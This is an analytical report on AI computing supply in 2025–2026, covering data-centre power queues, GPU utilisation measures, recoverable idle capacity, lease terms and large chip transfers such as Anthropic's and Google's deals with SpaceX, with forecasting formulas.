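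Connection queues show where developers want to build and where the grid will be overloaded, but the cost of staying in a queue is a better guide to whether a project is real. Texas now requires proof that the developer controls the site and a study fee of at least $100,000, and speculative filings have started to slow. Virginia will require a 14-year commitment and collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt, or up to $750 million for a 500-megawatt project, on contracts signed from January 2027. Forecasters should therefore give a Virginia contract signed on those terms a much higher chance of completion than a Texas request.

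### What shortens the wait

Some developers avoid the queue by generating their own power. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* counts four such sites completed in 18 months, with a combined 2 gigawatts. xAI's two sites near Memphis, which run on mobile gas turbines, account for 1.5 gigawatts of that. Projects relying wholly or partly on their own power make up nearly half of the capacity in Sightline's database but under 10% of its projects. Much of the announced total therefore depends on an approach with a short record.

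On-site power can be faster than waiting in a long grid queue, but its record is mixed. The Abilene site, which has its own gas plant, went offline for days at a time during its first winter because of faulty power and cooling equipment. Crusoe's chief executive put the cost of its data centres at $19.2 billion per gigawatt including the gas plants, compared with the usual $9–11 billion for a building without chips. Amazon's grid-powered site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, started at about the same time as Abilene and passed one gigawatt in March 2026, when it had five times Abilene's capacity.

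Leasing gets a company into a building sooner, and some neoclouds pay extra for faster delivery. But Vincent (2026) reports in *CBRE* that only about 150 megawatts, or 1.4% of 10.9 gigawatts, was vacant in the property firm's main markets in the first half of 2026. That is too little for one large AI campus. TechRadar's *AI data centers are taking over new capacity* (2026) reports that tenants worldwide leased a record 18 gigawatts in the third quarter and that 9.2 gigawatts were under construction. Many of those leases must therefore be for buildings that nobody has started. A forecaster should count these leases as planned capacity, and count each one only once.

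A data centre can also agree to use less power when the grid is strained, which reduces the new generation and transmission needed to connect it. Texas has made such cuts a condition for large new users. The lost work can be small, since a site that halved its power use for 100 hours a year would give up about 0.6% of its annual electricity. The cuts would matter more to a user who needed the chips during a heatwave or a winter storm.

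## Measuring idle capacity

A chip that is installed and powered may still be idle some of the time. Published utilisation figures range from 5% to 98%. Some of this range reflects real differences in use, but much of it comes from people using "utilisation" to mean different things.

### Four measures of the same machines

The table describes an invented cluster of 1,000 chips.

| Measure | What counts | Chips, on average | Utilisation |
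|---|---|---|---|
| Rented | A customer is paying for the chip | 950 | 95% |
| Assigned | The scheduling software has given the chip to a job | 800 | 80% |
| Busy | The chip is running a calculation | 600 | 60% |
| Share of peak | Useful operations, compared with the maximum possible | equal to 350 at full speed | 35% |

Every percentage here is a share of all 1,000 chips. An operator who counted only the assigned chips would report that 75% were busy.

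Anyone can rent the 50 chips that have no customer. Another 150 have a customer but no job, so a new user would need that customer's consent. Jobs hold a further 200 without using them, perhaps while waiting for data or for someone to send a request. The drop from 60% to 35% comes entirely from the busy chips, which run at 58% of top speed because they wait for memory or for each other. A forecaster who treated the missing 65% as idle chips, and then applied 35% utilisation to estimate how many operations those chips could perform, would count the same loss twice.

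Even the busy share can overstate how much of a chip is in use, because Nvidia's standard monitoring tool checks only whether anything is running. Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026, *Plenty of Room in the Middle*) point out that a job using one of the 108 compute units on an A100 can show up as 100% utilisation. They used a counter that averages over the compute units instead. Its readings, called "compute use" here, fall between the busy share and the share of peak.

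*Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (2025) describes a similar split for Google's TPU fleet, with separate efficiency measures for scheduling, for the software that keeps jobs moving, and for the program itself. For training, the scheduling measure counts only the time when all the chips a job needs are available together, so if a job needs 1,000 chips, time with only 999 available does not count.

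### What shared clusters report

*Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, covers 155,410 GPUs that Alibaba ran for 81 of its departments over six months of 2025. Jobs with guaranteed access took up 68% of the GPUs on average. Alibaba sold the leftover time at a discount to jobs it could evict, which raised the assigned share to 93%.

Online inference, which answers requests as they arrive, made up over half of the workload on Alibaba's GPUs, and its median compute use was 6%. Generative models filled 94% of a GPU's memory while using 5% of its compute units, so a second large model would not fit beside the first. Conventional models, such as those that recommend products, used little memory or compute, which left room for other jobs. But jobs that share a GPU can slow each other down, and few of Alibaba's users shared. The study leaves out the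 training of the largest models, which usually runs on separate clusters.

*Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (Zhang and Liao, 2026) found that 52.7% of 40 million job records in the same data never became ready to compute. A start that failed within a minute counts as much in this figure as a job that ran for a month, so it does not mean that half of the GPUs were idle. The paper also cites a review that reports GPU utilisation of 25–50% in production clusters at Alibaba, SenseTime and Microsoft.

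Clusters that one organisation devotes to developing language models look much fuller. In *SAKURAONE* (2026), jobs on 17 to 32 machines had a median utilisation of 98.4%, while smaller jobs spent most of their time at low utilisation. The 98.4% is almost certainly the share of time the chips were busy, because large training runs come nowhere near that share of peak speed. *A Practical Two-Stage Framework for GPU Resource and Power Prediction* (2026) examined jobs running VASP, a materials simulation program, on the American national supercomputer Perlmutter in March 2025. At least 90% of them reached more than 82% GPU utilisation, but that was each job's highest reading, and its average could have been much lower.

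University clusters can have long queues and idle chips at the same time. Sheinberg and colleagues monitored 319 A100s at Princeton for ten days in autumn 2024 and found that compute use was 29%. Yet jobs waited a median of nearly two hours for one GPU and two days for several. *DeepShare* (2026) found 19.8% compute use over a week on a 219-GPU university cluster. This was partly due to fixed monthly quotas, because groups used up their allowance in bursts and then left the GPUs idle.

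These figures are weak evidence about the industry. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026), which studied an academic cluster, warns against treating its average as typical of company fleets. Governments and universities together held under 20% of the computing power in the 2025 dataset of *Trends in AI Supercomputers*.

### Time lost in large training runs

A training run occupies its chips continuously but does not always make progress. When a part fails, the operators have to find the fault, restart the job and repeat any work done since the model was last saved. "Goodput" is the share of elapsed time spent on training steps that contribute to the finished model.

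*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the newest figures. Goodput was 81.3% in a 69-hour training job and 86.1% in a 25-hour one. In a separate 21.9-day run on 6,144 GPUs, the operators diverted the cluster to other purposes for 1.7 days, which would count as downtime for the run but not for the chips.

Longer runs elsewhere have lost less time. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) uses a similar measure, productive training time divided by elapsed time. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), ByteDance reached 97% over three months on 9,600 GPUs, despite more than 38,000 detected failures. Meta stayed above 90% on its 54-day Llama 3 run, which had 419 unexpected stoppages of all kinds.

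Other users could have done almost nothing with this lost time. If Meta lost at most 10% of 54 days, it lost less than 20 minutes per stoppage on average, and the chips were back at work before anyone else could have set up a job on them.

*The Ghost in the Datacenter* also reports that ByteDance's MegaScale system ran at 55.2% of peak speed on 12,288 GPUs. At that speed and 90% goodput, a run would do about half the work its chips could theoretically do, so the 40% of peak assumed earlier for a developer's 90-day project is slightly cautious.

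### The claim that 95% of enterprise GPUs sit idle

The 5% figure comes from Cast AI (2026), which sells software that cuts cloud costs. Cast AI measured clusters running Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many machines, on Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. The GPU data cover January 2025 to April 2026. Cast AI describes the sample as tens of thousands of clusters, and *Cast AI report finds 5% GPU use in Kubernetes clusters* (Knowles, 2026) gives the number as 23,000. TechRadar's *Why 95% of enterprise GPUs sit idle* turned the result into a claim that 95% of enterprise GPU capacity is unused. It is an opinion piece by an employee of io.net, which sells access to idle GPUs.

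Even if the readings are accurate, 95% of the GPUs may not be free for other work. Alibaba's online inference had compute use of 6% in a fleet where jobs held 93% of the GPUs. A company that keeps a model loaded all day to answer occasional questions will have a very low reading, but it has no GPU to lend unless it can unload the model or share the chip. Cast AI's report also uses "utilisation" in two senses. In its example of GPU sharing, a cluster starts at about 100% and rises to 200–300%, which appears to be the number of GPUs that jobs requested divided by the number provided.

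The sample also probably leans towards wasteful clusters. Cast AI measured the organisations before they switched on its automation, so they had a reason to look for savings. If the average gives every cluster equal weight, a test cluster with two GPUs counts as much as one with hundreds. The largest GPU cluster Cast AI describes in detail, with 136 H200s, sustained 49% utilisation.

Hyperscalers own most of the world's AI chips, and they use many of them for their own products or rent them to AI developers a whole data centre at a time. A forecaster can learn almost nothing about chips used in either way from a survey of companies that want to cut their cloud bills.

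Cast AI's report also contains evidence that the clouds had few unrented GPUs. Cloud companies sell unrented machines as "spot instances", which are cheap but can be taken back at short notice. At most 2% of the GPUs in the sample were spot instances, partly because the clouds offered none for most GPU types. In January 2026 Amazon raised the price of reserved blocks of H200s by 15%. The clouds had therefore probably rented out close to 100% of their good chips, however little the tenants used them.

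### Idle time that other work can use

Demand for inference follows the working day. At Runway, which makes video-generation models, the evening low can be less than half of the morning peak. If demand swung smoothly between a peak and half of that peak, a fleet large enough for the peak would be a quarter idle on average. *Borrowing the Night* (Dorsey and Kafonek, 2026) describes how Runway moves GPUs to research as demand falls and takes them back before morning. Each move takes 20 to 60 minutes, so the company plans them in advance instead of reacting to every dip.

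Runway's research teams also reserve GPUs that they do not always use. Kafonek and Dorsey (2026), in *No Idle GPUs*, report that letting interruptible jobs borrow these GPUs raised utilisation by more than 20 percentage points. The teams may wait 20–30 minutes to get them back. Alibaba pays users to release GPUs they won't need for a few hours, fills about 90% of the released time with other jobs, and evicts those jobs in 13 seconds on average. Both systems depend on jobs that save their progress often.

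Pooling saves the most GPUs when many models each get little traffic. In one of Alibaba's model marketplaces, 94% of the 779 models received only 1.35% of requests but took up 17.7% of about 30,000 GPUs. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets one GPU serve up to seven such models by switching between them partway through answers. Switching only between requests doesn't help much, because each answer takes so long. If 100 models each receive a request about every 27 seconds and take 17 seconds to answer it, nearly half are active at any moment.

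In production, Aegaeon cut the GPUs needed for several dozen models by 82%, from 1,192 to 213. The 979 GPUs it freed were about 3% of the 30,000. If every rarely used model in the marketplace allowed the same percentage saving, it would free about 15% of the 30,000.

### Idle time that must stay idle

Requests arrive in bursts, and a fleet with no slack falls behind. Dorsey and Kafonek give the example of 100 GPUs that can serve 100 requests a second and normally receive 95. If 110 a second arrive for two minutes, the backlog takes another four minutes to clear. In standard queueing theory, the average wait is proportional to 1/(1 − the share of time the GPUs are busy), so it doubles when that share rises from 90% to 95%.

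Large pools need proportionally less slack, because random bursts partly cancel out. Runway's engineers use this rule of thumb:

GPUs needed = average load + safety factor × √(average load)

The load is the number of GPUs that the average traffic would keep fully busy. With a safety factor of 0.72, a load of 2.8 needs 4 GPUs, which are busy 70% of the time, and a load of 386 needs 400, which are busy 96% of the time. Merging a hundred of the four-GPU pools would cut the total from 400 GPUs to about 292, if every GPU could run every model. The owner of a small cluster therefore needs idle capacity, much of which would be unnecessary in a larger pool.

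Operators also need spares for breakdowns and maintenance. If hardware fails at the rate of 2–5% a month reported for IBM's AI clusters, and repairs take a week, about 1% of machines will be out of service at any time.

Some idle chips cannot be used for a job because they are in the wrong place. Li and colleagues found that 5% of Alibaba's idle GPUs could not serve a job needing one GPU and eight processor cores, usually because the machine had run out of cores. For a job needing eight GPUs and 128 cores, the figure was 28%. Large jobs also run better when their GPUs are on the same part of the network. Alibaba's idle H20s could host 15 jobs of 256 GPUs if location did not matter, but only 4 if each job's GPUs all had to be behind a single network switch.

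### Estimating the recoverable share

The recoverable share is the part of a fleet's running capacity that is idle and that its operator could hand to other work without harming its own:

recoverable share = (unassigned share − reserve) × fit + poolable share

The reserve is what the operator keeps for failures, maintenance and sudden demand. The fit is the proportion of the remaining chips that can host the new job. The poolable share covers chips that existing jobs hold but could release through sharing. Chips running work that the operator could stop are a separate source of capacity and do not belong in this sum.

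The invented cluster has 20% of its chips unassigned. Keeping 5% of all chips in reserve leaves 15%, and a fit of 83% reduces that to about 12%. If pooling could release a quarter of the further 20% of chips that are assigned but not busy, it would add 5%. The recoverable share would then be about 17%, far less than the 65% that the share of peak might suggest.

The next table applies the formula to four groups, with low, central and high values. Chips are grouped by who controls them day to day, because a cloud company cannot lend out a tenant's idle time. The reserve is 5% throughout. The fit is 72%, 83% or 95%, taken from Alibaba's results for jobs of different sizes.

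| Who controls the chips | Unassigned (low / central / high) | Poolable (low / central / high) | Recoverable (low / central / high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large shared fleets | 7% / 12% / 32% | 1% / 4% / 8% | 2% / 10% / 34% |
| AI developers | 5% / 9% / 25% | 0% / 1% / 3% | 0% / 4% / 22% |
| Enterprises with small clusters | 5% / 10% / 20% | 10% / 25% / 50% | 10% / 29% / 64% |
| Universities and public laboratories | 5% / 10% / 20% | 3% / 15% / 40% | 3% / 19% / 54% |

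The central values are judgements. For large shared fleets, the low and high unassigned shares are Alibaba's figures with and without its discounted jobs. The central value assumes that most big operators fill idle time somewhat less thoroughly than Alibaba does. The high poolable value is roughly half the 15% figure from the marketplace, because online inference is only about half of Alibaba's workload. The high case for AI developers assumes that Runway's 20-point gain is typical of a company that has not yet started lending chips internally.

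For enterprises, Cast AI describes one cluster where sharing let 25 to 75 GPUs do the work of about 100. Because this is a vendor's showcase, the central case uses the smallest saving in the range and the high case uses the middle. For universities, the low estimate of the poolable share is 2.8%, the fraction of reserved GPU time at Princeton that went to jobs that never used their GPU.

These shares are averages over the day, so they include capacity that is free only at night. That capacity is usable for interruptible work but not for work that needs chips around the clock.

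The forecaster should weight each group by the computing power it controls. Enterprises and universities have the largest recoverable shares, but if together they control a tenth of the stock, even their high values add only about six percentage points to the world total. If large shared fleets control 60%, moving from the low to the high value for their recoverable share adds 19 points. Knowing the assigned share at a single hyperscaler would therefore improve a forecast more than another survey of small clusters.

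## Moving computing power between uses and users

Few chips in the largest fleets are idle, so a user who wants a lot of computing power quickly usually has to get chips that are already in use. How many of these chips can be reallocated depends on who uses them, what the leases allow and whether the chips suit the new job.

### Who uses the chips

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the computing power that five leading developers had at the end of 2025. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, which merged with SpaceX in February 2026. The figures cover all the chips each developer could use, including idle ones.

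| Developer | Median, million H100e | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Its own figures for electrical power |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | A guessed share of Google's running chips |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | A guessed share of Meta's running chips |
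| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Chip counts at its two main sites |
| Total | 6.1 | | |

Epoch AI checked the power-based estimate for OpenAI with an independent method, converting the company's reported 2025 cloud spending of $16.3 billion into chips at the rental prices of the time. This gave 1.64 million H100e, close to the 1.74 million estimated from power. The two methods differ more for the end of 2024, at 506,000 and 384,000 H100e, partly because Epoch AI had to guess how fast spending grew within each year.

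Anthropic's figure is less reliable because it comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors. According to the memo, Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power, but its cloud bill for 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its chips late in the year or paid less for them.

The estimates for Google and Meta depend on guesses about how each company divides its chips. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute serves its cloud business, which includes Gemini models for business customers and chips rented to outsiders. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models and research use 35% of that half and 57% of the other, or 46% of Google's running chips overall, with a range of 32–67%. Meta's laboratory gets about 52% of Meta's running chips, and the systems that choose advertisements and posts take most of the rest.

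If the deployment lag was one quarter, 16 million H100e were running, and the five developers' medians add up to 38% of that. With a two-quarter lag, fewer chips would have been running worldwide, but Google and Meta would also have had fewer, so the five developers' share would rise only to about 47%. They would have had more than half of the 16 million only if nearly all five were close to the top of their ranges. Epoch AI's conclusion that they probably used under half of the world's AI computing power therefore looks sound.

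The total probably leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. These could equal a quarter of OpenAI's fleet, or about 0.4 million H100e. Including them would raise the five developers' share by less than three percentage points. OpenAI could not switch them to research because Microsoft controls them.

Nobody has a full breakdown of who uses the other half of the stock. According to Epoch AI, likely users include smaller language-model developers, companies running open-weight models, and developers of AI for images, biology and robotics. A large developer that wants more chips from this half has to deal with many owners and renters.

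### Work that a company can pause

The quickest transfers happen inside one company, because nobody has to negotiate a lease. Runway, for example, moves GPUs between research and answering requests in under an hour.

Large developers have a lot of computing power they could move between uses. OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between research and serving users in 2025. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). At most 27% of that went on serving paying customers, and at least 66% went on training, research and the company's own use of its models. Anthropic runs all of its computing as one shared pool. Moving a tenth of the computing power used for training, research and internal work to paying customers would have raised the capacity serving them by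 about a quarter, if a dollar buys the same computing power for either use.

Anthropic told investors that customer demand consistently exceeded its available compute, but it did not move enough computing power from research to customers to end the shortage. It evidently expects the research to be worth more than the lost sales. A forecaster who treats all research chips as available to customers would therefore overestimate how much computing power a developer will move at normal prices, though not how much it could move in an emergency.

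OpenAI scaled back Sora, its video generator, in early 2026 to free computing power for its core services, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges 'Bubble' Narrative* (2026). This is evidence that developers will cut a product when they run short of computing power, but the article gives no number of chips, so the size of the gain is unknown. A company can also make this kind of cut only once per product.

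Chip owners with other businesses can redirect less computing power than their chip totals suggest. AI Central's newsletter article *Sold Out* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Google told Meta it could not supply all the Gemini capacity Meta wanted to buy. Google's cloud business had about $460 billion of signed orders still to deliver. Google is the world's largest owner of AI chips, but it could not or would not take enough computing power from its own projects to meet Meta's order. Meta told its staff to use less AI and moved content moderation to its own model.

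### What the contracts allow

Most large users rent their chips, so lease terms determine when those chips can go to someone else. Anthropic's share prospectus gives an unusually full account of its contracts. The table lists the largest contracts for which Tom's Hardware reports both an amount and exit terms.

| Supplier | Amount | Term | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of Google's TPUs) | About $161 billion | Five-year leases | Only after a default |
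| SpaceXAI (Nvidia GPUs) | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google (TPUs) | At least $114.5 billion | To July 2033 | Only if Google commits a serious breach |
| Amazon (Trainium and other chips) | At least $110 billion | To April 2036 | Only if Amazon commits a serious breach |
| Microsoft (Nvidia GPUs) | At least $44.9 billion | To May 2033 | Only after a serious breach, or for undelivered capacity |
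| Nscale (Nvidia GPUs) | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as late delivery |
| Lambda (Nvidia GPUs) | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Partly, if Lambda fails to secure its building in time |

Google, Amazon and Microsoft have take-or-pay terms, under which the customer owes a minimum even if it doesn't use the chips. In an earlier draft of the prospectus, Anthropic's planned spending was $518 billion or more, about 80% of it non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. A customer on such terms saves nothing by giving chips back, so it will release them only if its contract allows the transfer and a new user pays it enough.

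These sums are a poor guide to how many chips the contracts tie up today, because most of the money is for chips that suppliers have yet to deliver. Tom's Hardware calculates that the five largest deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything, while Anthropic's computing bill in the second quarter of 2026 was $5.6 billion. A forecaster looking two years ahead should not assume that anyone can rent newly delivered chips, because developers have already reserved many of them.

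Leases also expire too slowly to free much capacity. Suppose an owner leases out every chip for T years as soon as it arrives. The leases that end in the next year are then those on chips delivered between T − 1 and T years ago. If the stock grows g-fold a year and nobody retires a chip, their share of the total is:

share of stock whose first lease ends in the next year = g^(−(T−1)) − g^(−T)

If installed computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, 24% of it comes free each year under two-year leases, 10% under three-year leases and 1.5% under the five-year contracts that SemiAnalysis describes as typical. Growth of 1.5-fold would raise the five-year figure to 7%, but the chips that come free would still be the oldest.

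When a lease ends, the cloud company can renew it or lease the chips to a customer that wants more of them for longer. Small customers are at a disadvantage because large developers can fill a whole site. Erik Bernhardsson, who runs the computing firm Modal, said that Anthropic was "gobbling up a lot of the capacity", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource*. A forecaster adding up the supply of several users has to subtract the transferred chips from the supply of the customer that lost the lease.

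### Whether the chips suit the new work

A training run spread over many thousands of chips needs fast links between all of them, because the chips repeatedly exchange results and wait for each other. A model answering requests needs fast links only within the small group of chips that holds each copy. A cluster that is poorly suited to large training runs can therefore still be good for serving users.

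Colossus 1, the older of SpaceX's two sites near Memphis, has 200,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips and 30,000 of the newer Blackwells, by Epoch AI's count. If a training run gave every chip the same amount of work, each Blackwell would finish early and wait for the Hoppers. The site would then do the work of 230,000 H100 equivalents instead of its rated 276,000, a loss of 17%. Engineers can reduce the loss by giving faster chips more work, but that complicates the run. Serving users avoids the loss if each group of identical chips runs its own copy of a model.

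Developers short of capacity also accept smaller sites. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic originally wanted larger ones but began considering sites of at least 200 megawatts to get capacity faster. It has since become open to data centres as small as 50 megawatts. A 50-megawatt site run by a smaller operator could power about 43,000 H100e of new chips, which is too few for the largest training runs but enough to run many copies of a model.

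Memory limits which models a chip can serve. A 1.6-trillion-parameter model that just fits on 20 H100s would fit on 12 H200s, although the two chips count the same in H100e. Each user's conversation also takes up memory, so a fleet of older chips has less capacity for long tasks than its H100e total suggests.

Software can be a bigger obstacle than hardware. Nvidia chips made up about two-thirds of the world's stock in Epoch AI's January 2026 data, so a user whose programs run only on Nvidia GPUs could not use the other third. Anthropic is an exception because its software spreads work across Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Google chips, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026).

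Lenders already treat the difficulty of moving TPUs to new users as a risk. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026) reports that the credit-rating agency KBRA considers TPUs harder to lease to a new customer than Nvidia GPUs, because fewer companies can use them. In a $63 billion deal to buy TPUs and networking equipment for Anthropic, Broadcom promised lenders that if Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the amount outstanding, it will cover the gap, up to about $43 billion.

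A chip's location rarely matters for training but can matter for serving customers. Anthropic says that clients in finance, healthcare and government increasingly need their computing done in their own region to meet legal requirements. Spare chips in Tennessee cannot serve clients whose computing must be done in Europe.

The table estimates how long each barrier lasts. The times for contracts come from the terms above, and the others are rough judgements.

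| Barrier | What removes it | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's own interruptible work | A decision to pause it | Minutes to hours |
| A product the owner sells | A decision to shrink or close it | Weeks |
| A lease with a notice clause | Notice from either side | 90 days, after any lock-in |
| A take-or-pay contract | Expiry, or payment to the tenant | Years, or weeks if the tenant agrees |
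| Software written for other chips | Rewriting and testing | Several months |
| Slow links between chips | Rebuilding the cluster's network | Several months |
| Too little memory | Different chips | Permanent for the installed chip |
| The wrong region | New capacity there, or a change in the rules | A year or more |

Some of these delays overlap. A developer can adapt its software while a 90-day notice runs out, so the forecaster should take the longest of the overlapping delays instead of adding them up.

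### Two large transfers in 2026

The agreement that gave Anthropic all of Colossus 1 became public on 6 May 2026. The same day, Anthropic doubled the five-hour usage limits for paying users of Claude Code, its programming tool. It expected access to more than 220,000 GPUs and 300 megawatts within the month.

Colossus 1 could switch users so fast because almost every barrier was low. The site was already running, and its owner did not need it. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* quotes Elon Musk saying that SpaceXAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2. SpaceX's prospectus described the deal as a way to earn money from "unused compute capacity", according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. Anthropic's software already ran on Nvidia GPUs, and it wanted the chips mainly for serving subscribers. Few other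 sites of this size would meet all these conditions, so this transfer's speed is closer to a best case than an average.

Anthropic first agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity until May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June. Either side could leave on 90 days' notice (Willison 2026, quoting SpaceX's prospectus). The companies had expanded the deal several times by October, and Anthropic now expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, in December 2026.

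Payments had already risen by the third quarter, when one customer provided 34.5% of SpaceX's $14.6 billion revenue, or about $1.7 billion a month. Business Today's *SpaceX's AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the customer was Anthropic.

The new contracts are slightly harder to leave. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) reports that their lock-in periods end in January and March 2027, after which either side can give 90 days' notice, so the earliest they could end is late April and late June 2027. In November an unconfirmed summary of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts circulated on X, suggesting that the arrangement would not last beyond mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX was willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite. A forecast of Anthropic's supply for late 2027 should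 include some chance of losing these chips, and a forecast for the other developers should include the same chance that the chips become available.

Google signed a similar deal on 5 June. It will pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, roughly 280,000 H100e if they are Blackwells. The deal gave SpaceX until 30 September to provide them all, which is nearly four months, compared with less than one month for Colossus 1. If SpaceX missed that deadline, Google could cancel or, after a month's grace, take fewer GPUs for a lower fee, according to Engadget's *Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month*. Either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice after the end of 2026.

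Together, Colossus 1 and the Google deal cover about 560,000 H100e, or 2% of the roughly 25 million running worldwide in mid-2026. Some of the GPUs in the Google deal may have been new, because SpaceX did not say which site they were in and was still expanding Colossus 2. Those would be new deliveries sent to a different user, so a forecaster who had already counted them should not count them again as reallocated chips.

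SpaceX could rent out so much because its own fleet was growing fast. Its computing capacity rose from 0.6 gigawatts in September 2025 to 1.7 gigawatts a year later, according to Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3*. If Anthropic and a smaller tenant, Reflection AI, paid the same price per H100e as Google, the three tenants would use about 1.3 million H100e at full delivery. Epoch AI expects the two Colossus sites to hold about 2.1 million H100e by early 2027. That would leave SpaceXAI about 0.8 million, more than the 0.6 million it had at the end of 2025. An owner whose fleet has stopped growing would have to cut its own work to rent out as much.

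### The price of speed

Google's payments give the clearest price for a large block of chips at short notice. A month has about 730 hours:

- $920 million ÷ (110,000 GPUs × 730 hours) = about $11.50 per GPU-hour.
- $920 million ÷ (280,000 H100e × 730 hours) = about $4.50 per H100e-hour.

In August 2025, SemiAnalysis found prices on longer contracts that Epoch AI converts to $1.30–1.60 per H100e-hour. Google is paying about three times as much. H100 rents rose 45% during 2026, and raising the older prices by the same percentage brings them to $1.90–2.30, so Google is still paying about twice the going rate.

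Only part of the price difference is a premium for speed. Techzine's *Google to pay SpaceX $920M every month for xAI compute* reports that the deal also covers central processors, memory and other components. Ordinary GPU rentals include some of these too, but Google may be getting more central processors than usual. It wanted the capacity for Gemini Enterprise, its platform for AI agents, which run a lot of ordinary software alongside the model. Google can also leave after a few months, unlike a customer on a five-year contract. A Google spokesperson called the deal "bridge capacity".

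Google also owned a stake in SpaceX, which was about to sell shares to the public. The stake was about 5%, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX signs $920 million per month deal with Google*. At the planned valuation of $1.75 trillion, a 1% rise in SpaceX's value would have been worth nearly $900 million to Google, almost as much as a month's rent. Outsiders can't tell whether this affected the price, but the possibility is a reason not to treat $4.50 as the market rate.

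Anthropic's first contract cannot settle the question because its price per chip is uncertain. The $1.25 billion monthly fee would work out to about $6 per H100e-hour if it paid for Colossus 1 alone. It also covered part of Colossus 2, and SpaceX did not say how much, so $6 is an upper limit.

A developer short of chips can afford such prices. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $2.4 billion on computing for paying customers, so each dollar spent brought in nearly $7. If extra chips cost three times as much and earned the same revenue per chip, each dollar would still bring in more than $2. However, additional customers may pay less than the average one, and partners take a share of some sales.

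The same price may not persuade owners to rent out chips they already use profitably. Meta's advertising and recommendation systems ran on about 0.8 million H100e at the end of 2025. Renting all of them out at $4.50 an hour would bring in about $33 billion a year, but Meta earns over $200 billion a year from advertising. Meta would lose money if giving up the chips cut its advertising revenue by more than about a sixth. It could still profit from renting out the least useful ones, so high prices are more likely to free up part of many companies' fleets than all of one company's.

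### How far the largest developers can grow

OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their share of the world's computing power, mainly by taking a large part of each year's new chips. Epoch AI's headroom calculation shows how long that could last. It supposes that the two start with 20% of the running stock and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's stock triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

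share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

The share doubles in about two and a half years and exceeds 80% after five. The last column of the table shows how much of each year's growth in the world's stock the two would need.

| Year | Share of the world's stock at year end | Share of the year's new chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 30% |
| 2 | 36% | 40% |
| 3 | 47% | 53% |
| 4 | 63% | 71% |
| 5 | 84% | 95% |

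Other users would not have to give up any installed chips in these five years, and their total stock would keep growing, though by only 28% in the fifth year. In the sixth year the two developers would need more chips than the world added, so they would have to take some from other users or grow more slowly. If all five leading developers grew at this rate from their 38% share, they would reach that point during the third year.

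Epoch AI describes the calculation as a naive illustration, and the result is sensitive to the gap between the two growth rates. Epoch AI's May 2026 article cited forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5–6 gigawatts by the end of the year. The Indian Express later reported, citing two people who knew Anthropic's plans, that the company expected more than 3.5 gigawatts in 2026 and aimed to double that in 2027.

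Going from 1.4 to 3.5 gigawatts would roughly triple Anthropic's computing power if all the added chips were as efficient as new Blackwells. The world's stock has recently been growing about 2.6-fold a year, so Anthropic's share of it would grow only about 1.2-fold a year. At that pace, a 20% share would take nearly eight years to reach 80%. Doubling its electrical power again in 2027 might not keep up with the world's growth, unless the next generation of chips does much more work per watt.

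## How supply responds to a surge in demand

When one developer outbids another for chips, the world's total supply of computing power stays the same. The *supply elasticity* measures how much that total responds to price, as the percentage change in computing power offered for each 1% change in price over a stated period. If rents rise 40% and owners offer 4% more computing power within six months, the six-month elasticity is 0.1.

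A supply forecast has to state the period it covers, because owners can offer little more than idle or paused chips within days, while new chip factories take years to build.

### Why rents move first

If the number of chips can't change quickly, a surge in demand has to show up in the price. Rents rise until enough users give up or cut back:

rise in rents ≈ (growth in demand − growth in supply already on its way) ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

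Suppose demand at the old rental price outgrows scheduled supply by 10%, and users cut back by 0.3% for each 1% rise in price (a demand elasticity of 0.3). The price would then rise by about 29% if the supply elasticity is 0.05, but by about 8% if it is 1.

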